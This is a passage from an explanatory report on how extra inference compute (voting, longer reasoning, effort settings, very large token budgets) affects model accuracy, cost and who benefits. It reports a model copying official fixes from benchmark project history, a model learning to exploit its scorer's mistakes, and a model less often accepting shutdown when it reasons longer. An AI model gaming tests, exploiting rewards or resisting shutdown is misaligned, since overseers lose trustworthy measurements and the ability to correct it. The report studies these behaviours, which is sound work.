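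More samples make the counts more accurate, so fewer odd answers that the reward model might score too highly get through. The paper proves that its method can maintain its best performance as the number of samples grows, while a plain vote or a reward model used alone can get worse. The proof applies to a system that may return several answers, and a user who needs only one still depends on the reward model's first choice.

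Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open-weight models on 150 competition mathematics questions. A majority vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have left more than half the errors uncorrected.

They then had each model write eight programs to solve each question and replaced the majority-vote answer if at least six of them agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.59 errors per 100 questions and introduced none. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning by the same model almost never changed the result.

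Help from a stronger model corrected up to nine errors per 100, but Ma and Zhang found no case where a combined system was clearly better than the stronger model alone. For the weakest model, every combination scored lower than a vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone, so adding the weakest model's 16 answers used more compute and lowered the score.

### What a larger budget buys

If the majority answer stops changing after a few dozen samples, a rich user gains little by buying thousands. At Fable 5.2's price, 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $2.56 and 10,000 cost $400, but on such a question both give the same majority answer. Programs that stop sampling once the leading answer seems unlikely to change reduce even the smaller bill. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) cites an early version that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples with almost no loss of accuracy.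 It also notes that when a model already solves 98% of a test on its first attempt, most questions need only one sample.

This supports the argument that inference spending narrows the gap, but only between users of the same model. A better model has a higher ceiling, which a weaker model may never reach even with more votes. In Bay and Yearick's analysis of GSM8K, Llama-3-8B levelled off at 87% with up to 10,000 samples per question. Llama-3-70B reached 93% with a single sample, which takes only about nine times as much computation as one from the smaller model. A user can get that improvement by renting or downloading the larger model, but somebody must first have paid to train it.

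## Longer reasoning and where it stops helping

A longer chain of thought can change which answer a model gives most often, so it may improve accuracy beyond the limit of majority voting. This favours the largest developers if a model needs expensive training before long reasoning helps it. If long reasoning works in ordinary models without that training, a small user only has to pay for the tokens.

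### Teaching a model to reason at length

Developers teach long reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This method needs tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming problems with tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, without showing it any worked solutions written by people.

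For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its own reasoning. A program rewarded an answer for being correct and for setting out the reasoning and the result in the right format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the whole group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, and a correct result earns one point. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs hard problems and a starting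 model that can already solve some of them.

The reward did not depend on length, but the answers grew steadily longer during training. The model increasingly checked its steps, went back and tried other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

Accuracy and length could have risen together without one causing the other. A change late in training gives better evidence that length mattered. After about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the limit on each answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and accuracy and length both jumped at that point.

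DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output often mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added training stages to produce DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% with a single answer. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1.

OpenAI also used reinforcement learning for o1 but did not publish its method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one sample, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. A vote over 64 samples raised o1's score to 83%, and ranking 1,000 samples with a trained scoring model raised it to 93%. A single sample from o1 therefore scored 62 points higher than one from GPT-4o, while drawing and ranking 1,000 samples added another 19. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, a vote over 64 samples added less than one point. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy kept rising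 as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning. For some language tasks, it found that people did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o.

### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to get similar behaviour without reinforcement learning. They collected 59,000 questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning for each. They chose 1,000 examples that were difficult, varied and well formatted, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%, which the original model could not match even with a vote over 64 answers.

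Choosing the examples well mattered more than having many. A random 1,000 examples gave only 36.7%, while all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took more than 50 times as much computation.

A technique called budget forcing controls the length of the reasoning. When the model tries to stop reasoning, the program deletes the marker that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" and found three. The program can also insert the end marker early to make the model answer at once. Asking the model for a particular length worked less well, because it could not reliably count its own tokens and wrote longer steps when told to use fewer.

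Budget forcing, which prevents a model from stopping so that it reasons for longer, raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Anyone can use this method, but this model's improvement levelled off at about six extensions, and extending its reasoning too many times could send it into repetitive loops.

The 26 minutes also exclude the most expensive work, because Google had already trained the model that generated the examples, and Qwen's developer had already trained the model that learned from them. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a model learns to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pre-training, and that the 1,000 examples only activate this ability. If so, the expensive part of the training has already been done for models that anyone can download. Their model scored higher than an early version of o1 (44.6%) but well below the full o1. A model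 of the same size that learned from 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 72.6%, and they leave open whether 1,000 examples could do as well.

### Why the shorter answer is often the right one

Extra reasoning does not reliably help. When a model answers the same question several times, the answer with the longest reasoning is often the worst. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the answer with the shortest chain of thought was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a random one on mathematics tests. Across all the tests, the answer with the longest chain was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small models' wrong answers were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than their right answers to the same problems. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025)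 found the same relationship between length and accuracy in ten models, and also found that answers with less reviewing of earlier steps were more often right.

These comparisons do not show that the extra tokens caused the errors. Muennighoff and colleagues think that short attempts tend to start on the right track, while long ones tend to include a mistake that the model is trying to fix. If so, a long chain is a sign of an earlier mistake, and cutting it short would not correct the answer.

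The relationship between answer length and accuracy varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to a set of mathematics problems into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3%, at a length below the middle of the range, and fell to 44.4% in the longest tenth. Part of that drop is probably because harder problems produce longer chains. For Qwen3, which normally writes very long chains, accuracy hardly varied with length.

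Researchers can test whether later reasoning does harm by cutting a single chain of reasoning at different points. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) keeps the first few steps of a chain, has the model answer several times from there, and repeats this for later cuts. If accuracy is higher at an early cut than at the end, the steps in between made the answer worse. Choosing the best cut after seeing the results will exaggerate the harm somewhat, because some cuts do well by luck.

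*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but leaves the answer right, from harmful overthinking, which makes it wrong. A simple calculation shows how the same habit of rechecking can help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose that each extra round of checking changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability a, and a wrong answer to a right one with probability b. After many rounds:

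accuracy → b / (a + b)

With a = 5% and b = 20%, accuracy approaches 80% wherever it starts. Ten rounds raise accuracy from 40% to 78% on harder questions and lower it from 95% to 81% on easier ones. If training reduces a to 1%, the limit rises to 95% and the model can use many more rounds before they lower its accuracy.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks such answer changes in real models and finds that extended reasoning is associated with abandoning correct answers. It also finds that the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept benefiting from extra reasoning for longer than the model trained on 1,000 examples. This fits the idea that training determines how much reasoning is useful.

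According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models keep reasoning after they have found the answer because they either fail to recognise that it is right or cannot reliably check the steps that led to it. Some models even discard a correct answer the user has supplied and start reasoning again.

### Distraction and false leads

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one comparison, they told the model how much to reason, which tests the effect of asking for more. In another, they let the model choose how long to reason, drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The second comparison has the same weakness as the studies of short and long answers, since a chain may be long because the model was already having trouble.

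In one task, the model is given a prompt saying that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. When it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only when it chose how long to reason. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

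In these chains, models identify the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers, apparently to use everything in the question. Because a model builds on its own earlier text, one pointless calculation can lead to others.

Familiar wording can also mislead a model. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models recognised the famous puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

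In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were by far the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Showing it a few students with their actual grades largely corrected this. A user may therefore gain more by supplying examples than by paying for more reasoning.

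Longer reasoning can also change a model's stated attitudes. When asked whether it would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. It was the only model with a consistent trend of this kind, and reasoning length made little difference on most other safety questions.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures and tested models from 2025 or earlier. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. On logic puzzles, when the models chose how long to reason, nearly all of them did worse in their longer answers, but some improved when told to reason for longer.

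### Paying for more effort

Developers now commonly let customers choose how much a model reasons. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has about five or six effort settings. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models at different settings on mathematics, science, software repair and Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

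| Model and test | Reasoning off | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, SWE-Bench Pro | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 56.8 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 72.7 |

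Average accuracy usually rose with effort, though GPT-5.6-sol achieved nearly all of its gain on the contest problems at the low setting. Results on individual tasks were less predictable. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest.

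Chance alone can produce such reversals. If a model solves each task 80% of the time at low effort and 85% at high effort, a single run at each setting will show, on average, 12 tasks lost and 17 gained per hundred at high effort, even though high effort is better on every task. Sun and colleagues accept that the reversals are about as common as chance would predict. Their study shows that a customer who pays for one run at high effort may get a failure where a cheaper run would have succeeded, but it does not establish that high effort makes a model worse at particular tasks.

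Some of the apparent benefit of high effort also came from copying. The original SWE-Bench Pro files included each software project's history, which sometimes contained the official repair. GPT-5.6-sol read the official repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest setting. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash still gained 18 points from low to highest effort, but these figures are imprecise because they come from only 44 tasks.

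Higher effort reliably raised the cost. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on the original SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the model took nearly twice as many steps and had to reprocess a growing record of its work at each step. Switching reasoning off could also raise the cost. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna needed about four times as many steps as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

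Much of the additional work was checking, but the checks did not always test what mattered. In a software cleanup task, GLM-5.2 did more checking at its highest effort setting but deleted a record it was supposed to keep. Its run at lower effort passed. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* describes similar results on more than 150 web research tasks, where three of the four best models scored no better at higher effort.

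A customer who can check the result can start at low effort and pay for high effort only after a failure. In data from 113 long software tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76.8% this way, at an average cost of $3.80 per task. When allowed two attempts at very high effort, it solved 79.9% for $6.04 per task. A customer who could afford the second approach would therefore get about three percentage points more tasks solved for about 60% more money. Without a way to check the result, customers cannot tell even afterwards whether they needed the extra reasoning.

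### Cheap to copy, but limited by training

Long reasoning soon spread beyond OpenAI. DeepSeek published a working method within months of o1's announcement, and new models now commonly include settings for reasoning effort.

DeepSeek's figures also suggest that the first reasoning models needed little additional training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its reinforcement learning. If every answer had reached the length limit, they would have totalled about 0.2 trillion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train the underlying model. By the approximate formulas given earlier, generating those answers and learning from them took at most about 2% of the computation used for pre-training. The estimate leaves out failed experiments and the additional computation that very long texts require, and it does not cover how much computation developers use for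 reinforcement learning now. But it suggests that the main barrier to a new competitor in early 2025 was getting a strong base model. DeepSeek then removed that barrier for others by releasing its own.

The method is harder to copy for work that is difficult to check. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning sparingly for tasks such as writing, because long training against a scoring model taught its model to exploit the scorer's mistakes. It also used little reinforcement learning for software engineering, because each check took too long.

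As Ord noted, how much reasoning a user can usefully buy also depends on how the developer trained the model. Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, and the training of Inkling, another open-weight model, penalised every token at a rate that depended on the effort setting. As Sun and colleagues point out, such training doesn't guarantee that a higher setting will do better on a given task. A rich user who forces a model to reason past its useful length may get loops or abandoned answers, although some recent models keep improving well beyond the budgets used in their training. Longer reasoning therefore gives rich users only a limited advantage over others using the same model. A developer that can train its model to use longer chains has a larger advantage, as long as its rivals' models lack the same training.

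OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought and gave competition as one of its reasons. This prevents rivals from copying them, the way Muennighoff and colleagues copied chains from Google's model. Hiding the chains could not stop DeepSeek, whose R1-Zero learned to reason from checkable answers without anyone else's chains. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pre-train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

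## What very large budgets buy on hard tasks

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles at two budgets. o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation. The larger budget roughly halved the number of failures, but each tenfold increase in computation added only about five points. Even with the smaller budget, o3 matched the average worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who scores about 75% according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. ARC Prize has since introduced ARC-AGI-2, the harder version on which Poetiq outscored Google.

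In tests from 2026, budgets far above the usual still improved results on some tasks but made almost no difference on others.

### Fifty million tokens for about $10

Before late 2025, testers had little reason to pay for very long runs, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. That changed with models released around November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on cyber tasks.

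AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have made them seem beyond the models' abilities.

The average run with this limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Many runs presumably ended early, and much of a long run is earlier text that the model rereads, which developers usually bill at a discount. A student with one task could therefore afford any budget in the range where AISI saw improvement.

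AISI and Irregular also looked for the budget per attempt that gives the best value, dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts produce 2 successes at $1 per attempt, 20 at $5 and 30 at $20. Each success then costs $50, $25 and $67 respectively. The measured cost per success also fell and then rose as the budget grew, because beyond some point the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A customer who cares about price should choose the budget where this cost is lowest, but a rich customer who badly needs the answer may spend more per attempt to get more successes, at a higher cost for each.

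### Seven tests with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether this holds outside cybersecurity. They ran three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, which uses medical conversations marked against criteria written by doctors. They also used earlier AISI results from up to ten models on 71 short cyber tasks and one long cyber exercise with 32 steps, with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

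On the five main tests, each run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens. The model could reason for up to 16,000 tokens at a time. Whenever the record of its work passed 130,000 tokens, it replaced the older part with a summary, so a run could continue far beyond the length of text the model can read at once. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended early if it submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Every model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, it received feedback on whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, a score), and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

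This table shows the average improvement from the budget that published tests typically use to the largest budget in the study. Where typical budgets vary, the starting point is the highest of them. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
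| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Very large budgets produced raw gains on mathematics and expert questions but hardly any on software. The raw gain is misleading for Terminal-Bench, a software test whose typical budget was already so large that the study raised it by only 37%. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, though a projection from such a small increase deserves little weight. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, starts from a lower budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%.

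The FrontierMath result is the least certain. It is based on only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the gain amounts to about one and a half problems. The reported margin of 11 points is nearly as large as the gain.

On HealthBench, raising the token budget to 625 times the usual 16,000 added a third of a point to scores. All six models had stopped improving within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues can't say whether this was because the models lacked medical knowledge, the grading was at fault or the set-up didn't suit the task. Splitting the budget into ten separate attempts raised the share of conversations with at least one above-median answer from 50% to 78%, but a patient would not know which of the ten answers to trust.

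At the largest budget, every model was still gaining more than one point per tenfold increase in tokens on Terminal-Bench and the 71 cyber tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and most of the later ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens. In the long cyber exercise, both the oldest and the newest model stopped improving, but the newest did so at a much higher score.

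The models also left much of their token budget unused. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every test except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, so a rich user who doubled the limit on those tests would have gained almost nothing. A different program might have pushed the model to try a new approach, so McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a minimum for what large budgets can do. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback used all their tokens, which helps explain why scores there were still rising.

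### What counts as a success

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any answer submitted during it was right, even when the model had not been told which one. This is a form of coverage, so it overstates how well a model performs without help.

Scoring runs without feedback by the first or last answer instead lowered results on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, as in the failures of longer reasoning described earlier. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working repair kept it. In a small trial, another model could often pick out the right answer on some of the tests, which recovered much of the loss.

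The benefit of telling a model that its answer was wrong before it tried again also varied by benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, perhaps because an agent can run the software and learn from the errors. On FrontierMath, where the models could also run programs, feedback made no clear difference.

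In practice, people who can check expert answers seldom need to ask the question. A customer could therefore expect a gain closer to the one without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, 8.3 points for 78 times the budget, than to the average of 11.9 points. Even the 8.3-point figure is generous, because any right answer counts.

### Newer models make better use of large budgets

A newer model can score higher because it solves more tasks, solves the same tasks more often or uses fewer tokens on each. McFadyen and colleagues measured the three separately:

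- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes to solve one of those tasks.

Suppose an older model can solve 40 out of 100 tasks and succeeds on each of those in 60% of runs, while a newer model can solve 60 and succeeds on each in 80% of runs. Together, the gains in reach and reliability double the average success rate on the whole test, from 24% to 48%, even if both models use the same number of tokens.

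Newer models had greater reach on all five main tests and the short cyber tasks. They were also more reliable on all of these except HealthBench, but more efficient on only four of the six. Reach and reliability improved most on the hardest tasks in FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the cyber set. Efficiency is hard to compare because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, but the overall pattern was similar on tasks that every model could solve.

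A test with a small budget can miss much of this progress. AISI measured the longest cyber task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. For the best models at the time, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. AISI also found that the length had grown about 60% faster over the previous year when measured at the larger budget. However, the newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

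Money for inference is therefore worth most to someone who also has the newest model. On FrontierMath, extra tokens soon stopped helping older models. Among users of the newest models, those who can pay for 50 million tokens now have a larger advantage over those who can pay for 2.5 million. But if a run costs $10, as it did in AISI's March tests, nearly every business can afford the larger budget.

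### Large tasks and large bills

Part of the growth in budgets comes from giving models longer tasks. On cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. The long cyber exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

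At Fable 5.2's list price, a billion input tokens cost $8,000, not counting output. That is a lot for a single answer, but perhaps not for several weeks of an engineer's work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising bills. Users may be giving the model larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may be spending more on tasks of the same size, which raises the model's cost relative to a person's.

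Only the second kind of spending clearly favours rich users. A small company that could afford an engineer for a month can afford a model that does the same work for less. But it may be unable to match a rival that pays 50 times as much to have the same job done slightly better.

AISI fitted a power law relating the tokens a task needs to the time it would take a person, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. At an exponent of 1, a 40-hour task takes 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so each hour of human work costs the same to replace. At 0.7, it takes only 13 times as many, so each hour costs less to replace on longer tasks. However, AISI's examples rise much faster, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. If those round figures are more accurate, very long tasks become expensive even compared with paying a person, and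 large budgets matter more.

### Budgets larger than any in training

Models that learn by reinforcement learning are trained on tasks with a limited amount of computation. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether a method keeps benefiting from extra computation beyond that limit, which he calls compute extrapolation. He thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 lacked it. Such a model, if trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning, would use up to that many well but gain nothing from a million.

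His definition allows for a few unusually long training tasks, from which a model would learn little. It sets N as the amount of computation per task such that tasks using N or less account for 99% of all training computation. A method shows compute extrapolation if its performance still improves when it uses more than N on a task.

Tillman describes the strength of the effect with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. If performance rises until the model uses 20 times N, the ceiling is 20. The slope compares the improvement beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict. With f(C) for the performance that the trend up to N predicts at computation C, the slope is the number p for which:

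performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 60% at N and the earlier trend predicts 80% at ten times N. If it scores 70%, p is 0.5. It would be 1 if the trend continued unchanged and 0 if the extra computation did not raise the score.

The ceiling limits how much even the richest user can usefully spend on any one task, so it matters to the dispute over who gains. If it is close to 1, the developer decides during training how much inference is worth buying, and all its customers hit the same limit. If it is in the thousands, a customer with a thousand times the usual budget can get results that others can't. Tillman expects many methods to have ceilings between 1,000 and 1,000,000, or no ceiling at all, with the highest in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress.

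A high ceiling could also help a smaller developer. Training on very long tasks is expensive, and a company whose model keeps improving beyond N can train it on shorter tasks and leave the long runs to customers. But the company first has to learn how to build such a model. Tillman believes leading developers began to master this only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

His evidence is indirect, since outsiders seldom know how much computation a developer used per task in training. AISI's results fit his account but can't confirm it. The budgets that McFadyen and colleagues call typical are those of published tests, and developers may have trained their newest models on much longer runs, in which case the long test runs would resemble their training. Some of the gain may also come from the program around the model, such as the summaries that let it continue past the usual limit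 on how much text it can process.

### Plateaus that are expensive to find

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that performance often levels off only at budgets larger than testers can afford. A single score hides both what a model can do and how risky it is, according to the abstract of his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He proposes that testers publish curves of performance against computation, and that companies' safety rules account for realistic use with large budgets.

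Five runs on each of 71 short AISI cyber tasks, at $10 a run, would cost about $3,550 per model. If testers raised the limit a hundredfold and the cost grew in proportion, the total would be about $355,000 per model.

Brown's argument fits Terminal-Bench and the cyber tasks, where no model had levelled off at the limit, but not HealthBench, where the plateau came within 16,000 tokens and cost almost nothing to find. The plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found in every period of model releases also count against the argument. A flat curve may still be caused by the program that runs the model, as the runs that ended in repeated answers suggest. But nobody with a limited budget can test a claim that the real plateau is always further out, and OpenAI, which sells tokens, benefits if customers believe it.

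Large developers are best able to find out where a model's performance levels off as compute increases, because they can run their own models at cost. A developer that knows this can judge when to spend a million dollars on one problem, while its customers and rivals have to guess.

### Open problems in mathematics

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, with budgets ranging from about a hundred dollars to millions. The largest known budget went to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, and a computer-checkable version. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest ...*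 (2026). Formally checking the proof took another 17 hours.

OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates it at about $2.7 million. Few universities could spend that much on one question without knowing whether the attempt would succeed.

OpenAI has not reported trying the problem with less computation, so the run doesn't show that so much was needed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also been working on the problem for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model anyone could pay for. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that they had a breakthrough on August 15, about two weeks before OpenAI launched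 its agents in response to rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and says he got no answer. The large budget may therefore have replaced months of expert work rather than produced a result that smaller budgets could not.

OpenAI's next release suggests that many hard problems can be solved with far smaller budgets. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute used at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's expensive subscription service.

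OpenAI did not convert those hours into tokens or dollars. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly guess that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Binder gets an average of $110 from nine problems with usable data. Converting a proof into a computer-checkable form cost more than finding it, averaging $940 over 49 problems. Binder warns that all these figures are highly uncertain because the companies publish little about the computation they use.

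The cost per result also excludes failed attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it got a result on roughly one in eleven. If the failed attempts took as much computation as the successful ones, each published result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. All 4,000 problems would then have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, about as much as the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

At least one of the October results probably took much more than three hours. It proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had never been able to exclude. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computation. In November, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the full Riemann hypothesis.

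Slight evidence suggests that extra effort helps with the most famous problems. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers. From May to the start of December 2026, AI systems, or people working closely with them, solved five of the top ten and about a third of those ranked between 31 and 300, so fame made little difference below the very top. Binder suggests that the top ten may have received more effort or that the difference may be luck, but ten problems are too few to tell.

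For most of the October results, OpenAI's advantage came more from keeping a strong model in-house than from running it for longer. A mathematics department could pay a few hundred dollars for an attempt, and even several thousand for a problem it cared about, but it could not use the model because OpenAI had not released it.

The October release also gives results at only one level of compute. OpenAI published ten of its prompts, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and the number of problems attempted. Its announcement does not report how much computation was spent on the roughly 3,600 problems without a result, or how many of them the model could solve with thirty hours of thinking instead of three.

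## Whether extra inference can replace a larger trained model

A mathematics department that can't use OpenAI's unreleased model could run a weaker one for much longer. Whether the weaker model would find the same proofs depends on how far extra inference can make up for less training. Researchers express this as an exchange rate, which is how many times more inference compute a model needs to match one trained with ten times as much compute. If the rate is low over a wide range, a developer with a small training budget could catch up by using more inference compute. If the rate rises on hard tasks, or no amount of inference is enough, the developer with the better-trained model stays ahead.

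### From a board game to language models

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early measurement of how much inference compute can be replaced by training compute. Jones trained about 200 neural networks through self-play on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Each network chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, and Jones could change the size of this search after training. On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed about a fifteenth of the compute per move to play equally well.

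The two factors are similar, but they apply to very different amounts of compute, because a training run takes vastly more than one move. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to improve play in one position, while training has to improve it in every position that might arise. The player must then search again at the next move.

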